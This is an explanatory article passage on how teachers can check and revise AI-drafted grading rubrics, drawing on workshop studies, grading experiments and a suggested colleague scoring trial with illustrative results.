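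Riahi and colleagues don't state how many teachers answered this survey, but it was almost certainly 16. One of the averages is 3.9375, or 63/16, and no other number of teachers up to 25 could produce that average from whole-number ratings. If the nine missing teachers liked the tool less, the averages are too high. Even if they didn't, the 95% interval for the 4.13 average runs from about 3.6 to 4.6.

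The high rating for clear levels is consistent with what the teachers said in discussion. Three of the five groups said that the middle levels of a rubric, such as 2, 3 and 4, were hard to tell apart, but they were talking about writing rubrics themselves. The drafts may have seemed so clear because a generator supplies the wording that teachers find hardest to write.

A teacher who finds a rubric's levels clear knows that she can interpret them, but she can't tell from reading them whether a colleague would interpret them the same way. For example, one level of MagicSchool's brick-wall rubric allows "minor logical errors". Suppose a program puts every second row of bricks in the wrong place. One teacher might call the error minor because fixing it takes one line of code, while another might call it serious because the whole wall looks wrong. Both could rate the rubric 5 out of 5 for clarity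 and still give the program different scores.

The teachers had only one program to score, so they never had to decide which of two similar programs deserved the higher level. Some sensibly wanted to try the tool on weaker or incorrect work before relying on it. Nine of the 25 had never taught computer science, so they had little experience to judge by.

### Three ways to find a fault

The faults in a draft call for different kinds of checking.

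| How to find the fault | Typical faults |
|---|---|
| Compare the rubric with the class and the curriculum | Wrong emphasis, missing criteria, unsuitable vocabulary |
| Read across each row | Attributes that come and go, levels that repeat each other, uneven steps |
| Score essays with a colleague | Boundaries that teachers draw in different places |

A teacher has the clearest advantage over the generator when comparing the rubric with the class and the curriculum. In the workshops, the AI system treated an optional feature of the assignment as a main criterion, a mistake that only someone who knew the assignment could have recognised.

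The teachers disagreed about who benefits most from these tools. Two groups thought they worked best for experienced teachers, because novices might simply copy and paste the draft. Another thought they would most help teachers with limited subject knowledge. Both views may be right, since the teachers who most need a draft are also the least able to see its flaws. A teacher interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) described a similar danger, that AI gives incorrect content a polished structure and a teacher without subject knowledge passes it on.

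Other teachers in those interviews caught errors by checking AI-generated material against the textbook. Teachers can check a rubric's criteria against the curriculum in the same way, but a curriculum rarely defines the boundary between a 3 and a 2.

Grand Valley State University tells instructors to review each cell of an AI-drafted rubric for accuracy. That is useful, but a row can have faults even if every cell is accurate, and finding them requires reading across the row. Goldberg (2014), in *Revising an Engineering Design Rubric*, describes how she looked for such faults in a rubric for students' engineering portfolios. She calls a key word an "orphan" if it appears at only one level and a "widow" if it is missing from only one. In the draft, one row mentioned "primary" goals only at level 4, and another mentioned sources at every level except the top one.

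Goldberg also compares a rubric to a staircase, whose steps should be the same height. One row in the draft covered how well students supported a design with mathematics and science. At level 2, at least one claim lacked proper support, and at level 3 every claim had it. Level 4 also required a qualified consultant or mentor to verify the information, and level 5 required more than one. The step from 3 to 4 is far bigger than the others, and a student who can't find a consultant or mentor can't reach level 4.

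An AI tool can help with this kind of reading. One participant in Bai and colleagues' rubric-writing experiment said they noticed an overlap in their rubric only because the tool flagged it.

Reading across a rubric's rows won't settle where teachers draw the boundaries between levels. Goldberg rewrote the engineering rubric so that each level of a row covered the same things in the same order. Yet in one revised row, level 4 requires a student to address the concerns of "some" primary stakeholders, and level 3 those of "at least a few". A portfolio that covers three stakeholders could fit either level. Goldberg is a specialist who was looking for faults, so a busy teacher is unlikely to do better by reading alone. She regarded any rubric as provisional until people had tried it out.

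Goldberg also explains why the middle levels cause so much trouble. Students at the top have done everything well and students at the bottom have done almost nothing, but there are many ways to be partly right. One student may support a design with excellent mathematics and no science, while another uses a little of both. Goldberg therefore gives raters more than one route to a middle score, often by using "and/or". This makes room for more kinds of work, but each added route is another chance for two levels to overlap.

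### How fixing one cell can break the row

A teacher might think level 3 of the original evidence row, "Relevant evidence that supports the claim", is too vague and add a number to it.

| Level | Use of evidence, after the edit |
|---|---|
| 4 | Highly relevant evidence that strongly supports the claim |
| 3 | At least two pieces of relevant evidence that support the claim |
| 2 | Some evidence that partly supports the claim |
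| 1 | Little or no evidence |

The new cell is an improvement on its own, but it leaves no obvious place for an essay with one relevant fact that fully supports the claim. Such an essay has too little evidence for a 3, and level 2 is for evidence that only partly supports the claim. An essay with one outstanding fact can also get a 4 without meeting the new requirement for a 3.

To close the gap, the teacher changes level 2 to "One or two pieces of relevant evidence that support the claim". The essay with one fact now fits, but an essay with two facts fits both 2 and 3. She removes the overlap by changing "One or two pieces" to "One piece". She then has to add "at least two pieces" to level 4 and change level 1 to "No relevant evidence that supports the claim". Every essay now fits a level, but teachers may still disagree about which evidence is "highly relevant".

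After editing a rubric or regenerating part of it, a teacher can quickly check it by imagining an essay just above and just below each boundary and seeing whether each fits exactly one level. In Teams, a teacher can have the AI system rewrite a single column, which changes one level of every criterion but not the adjacent levels. That could create a gap or an overlap in every row. Regenerating a whole criterion in Canvas is safer in this respect because all its levels change together, but the new row may repeat something in another row.

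### What teachers change

There are few records of how teachers edit AI-drafted rubrics. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of Colleague AI with 19 teachers in Washington state, 13 of whom returned a survey. More than 60% said they could use the AI-drafted rubrics, mostly after minor changes, and nobody reported making major changes. Another 7% said the rubrics were unusable, and roughly a quarter didn't try them.

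These are the teachers' own descriptions, and a "minor" change can have a large effect on scores. For example, replacing "partly" with "mostly" could move a third of the class to a different level.

Software logs are more reliable than teachers' memories, but the best ones concern feedback rather than performance-level descriptors. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 AI-written comments on students' short answers, which 117 teachers could accept, edit or rewrite. The teachers left 77.8% of the comments unchanged, and 57 teachers never edited any. When teachers did edit a comment, they usually shortened it, from 48 words to 41 on average, and often replaced an explanation with a simple correction.

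Teachers may take more care over a rubric, since it affects every student in the class. The AI system also had an advantage, because teachers had already told it whether each answer was correct. But the logs show that teachers who can edit AI-written text won't necessarily do so.

How much people edit also depends on the kind of text. In *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of AI-generated lesson plans, reviewers rated 96% of 7,744 content blocks suitable for the classroom, but the learning objectives were often superficial and needed extensive edits. Objectives are the part of a lesson plan most like a rubric's criteria, so a teacher with limited time might edit the criteria first.

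### Do teachers catch AI errors?

If teachers make few edits, the drafts may be good or the teachers may be missing faults. Researchers can tell which by planting errors and seeing whether teachers correct them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with grades in an experiment involving 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the grade came from a colleague and told the others that it came from an AI system. They also varied the student's work. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2. Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured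 its distance from the fair grade, which they called the fairness gap.

| Proposed grade | Fair grade | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Goulas and colleagues report that when the grade was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The effect was clearest among humanities teachers and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

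When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. But this estimate was imprecise (95% interval −0.63 to 0.41), so the effect could still be as large as the one for harsh grades. In a combined analysis, the AI label widened the gap significantly more when the grade was harsh than when it was lenient.

The gaps under both labels are more worrying than the difference between them. A teacher who accepted the proposed grade would have a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully would have a gap of 0. The averages were between 1.4 and 1.9, so about half the error or more remained, even though the teachers could see which answers were right. Some may have had reasons to weight the answers unequally, but that probably doesn't explain all of the remaining error.

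The experiment tested corrections to grades, so applying its results to rubrics is an inference. Catching a bad descriptor may be harder, because nobody has marked a rubric's cells right or wrong. But a teacher editing a rubric knows her own assignment and usually has more time.

Several teachers in workshops run by Riahi and colleagues found the AI system's scoring harsher than their own. A descriptor that demands too much is the closest parallel to a harsh grade. In a lesson-planning rubric published by the University of North Florida, ChatGPT added innovation to the top level although the assignment hadn't asked for it. If teachers are more willing to accept severity from an AI system, they may leave such requirements in. A teacher can reduce this risk by writing down what a 3 should require before she reads the draft.

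### Does editing improve the scores?

The most detailed record of edits to AI-drafted rubrics comes from software engineering. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied rubrics for judging patches (proposed bug fixes) at Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each of 50 bugs from a description of the bug and a known correct fix. One engineer then edited each draft and explained the changes, and another checked them.

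The engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. The median edit was 14% of the draft's length. They deleted text from 39 drafts, reworded 14 and added something to only three. Most often they removed unnecessary requirements, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drafts tended to be wordy rather than incomplete. But the engineers may also have overlooked omissions, because a missing requirement isn't on the page to be noticed.

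Gemini then used the rubrics to judge 115 patches. Its agreement with the human raters' final decisions (kappa) was 0.38 with the draft rubrics and 0.57 with the edited ones. This is good evidence that editing can help, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret because the human raters had also used the edited rubrics, which probably raised Gemini's agreement with them.

Even with the edited rubrics, the three human raters initially disagreed about 34 of the 115 patches. In 15 cases a rater had overlooked a requirement, and in eight the rubric was ambiguous. In another nine, the raters disagreed about whether to accept a patch with unnecessary changes. Deleting the rule about minimal changes may have contributed to this. The rule was too strict for some bugs, but without it the raters had to make up their own. Shi and colleagues now suggest adding a clear rule that such patches are invalid.

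All the editors and raters co-wrote the study, so they probably understood the rubrics better than most users would. A teacher who emails an edited rubric to colleagues can't assume they will understand it equally well.

An edit can therefore solve one problem and cause another. *RubricWorld* (2026) describes an automated system that guards against this by testing each change to an AI grader's rubric on separate, human-scored answers before accepting it. Teachers can similarly test their edits on essays they haven't used before.

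### A trial that a school can run

Suppose a teacher has edited an AI-drafted evidence row and four colleagues are willing to test it. They need 40 essays on the same assignment, ranging from weak to strong, with the names removed. They randomly divide the essays into two sets of 20.

1. The four colleagues form two pairs. Everyone scores the first set alone and writes down the scores before discussing any essay. The second pair's scores go into an envelope.
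2. The first pair compares scores and counts the disagreements at each boundary.
3. The first pair and the teacher who edited the rubric reread the essays that caused disagreement at the worst boundary. They work out why it happened and revise the wording.
4. The second pair, who have heard none of this discussion, score the second set of essays with the new wording.
5. The group opens the envelope and compares the second pair's disagreements before and after the revision.

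The envelope helps account for luck. The first pair picks a boundary because it had many disagreements, but some of those will have happened by chance, so the number would probably fall on fresh essays even if nobody changed a word. The second pair's first set of scores didn't influence the group's choice of boundary, so it is a fairer starting point. A department with only three teachers can still run the trial with one pair, but it won't be able to tell how much of any improvement came from luck or discussion.

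For the third step, Goldberg gives a useful set of questions from the 2011 pilot of the engineering rubric:

- Does the student work show something important that the rubric leaves out?
- Would anything missing from the descriptors help raters decide?
- Does the rubric repeat itself?
- Is any of the wording ambiguous?
- Does following the wording ever lead to a score that feels wrong?
- Should there be more levels, or fewer?

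Asking teachers which scores feel wrong can reveal a fault in the rubric that counting disagreements misses. Two teachers may both give an essay a 2 because the rubric requires it, although both think it deserves a 3. Teachers should note such essays while scoring.

They should leave the rewriting until later, though. In the study by Bai and colleagues, six people tried writing a rubric and using it immediately, and one of them said that judging the rubric and the essay together felt like "my brain was splitting in two". When the group does revise, it should change one boundary at a time, or it won't know which edit made the difference. Goldberg warns that revisions after a pilot can easily bring back old faults, such as orphans and uneven steps, so the group should read across the whole row again before the second pair starts.

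### What twenty essays can establish

These made-up results show the number of disagreements in each set of 20 essays. All of them are by one level.

| Boundary | First pair, old wording | Second pair, old wording | Second pair, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 5 |

After the group revised the boundary between 2 and 3, the second pair's disagreements there fell from five to one. This is encouraging, but it is far from certain that the new wording caused the drop. If the wording made no difference, six disagreements would still split at least this favourably between the two sets about 9% of the time, and the second pair had also had more practice by then. Disagreements between 3 and 4 rose from two to three, which is too small a change to mean anything, though the group should check that the new level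 3 hasn't made a 4 harder to recognise.

A small trial is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. One essay that plainly fits both level 2 and level 3 is enough to show that the wording overlaps. But even if the second pair had agreed on all 20 essays, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%. A kappa from this trial would also be too imprecise to present as the rubric's reliability, since even the earlier example with 40 essays had an interval from 0.21 to 0.64.

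The choice of essays affects the results too. The group deliberately included very weak and very strong essays, which are usually easy to score. In an ordinary class, where most essays might deserve a 2 or a 3, teachers would probably disagree more often.

A teacher without willing colleagues can score 20 essays, put the scores away and score the same essays again a few weeks later. If she moves several of them between 2 and 3, the boundary is unclear even to the person who edited it. If her scores stay the same, she applies the row consistently, although a colleague might still apply it differently.
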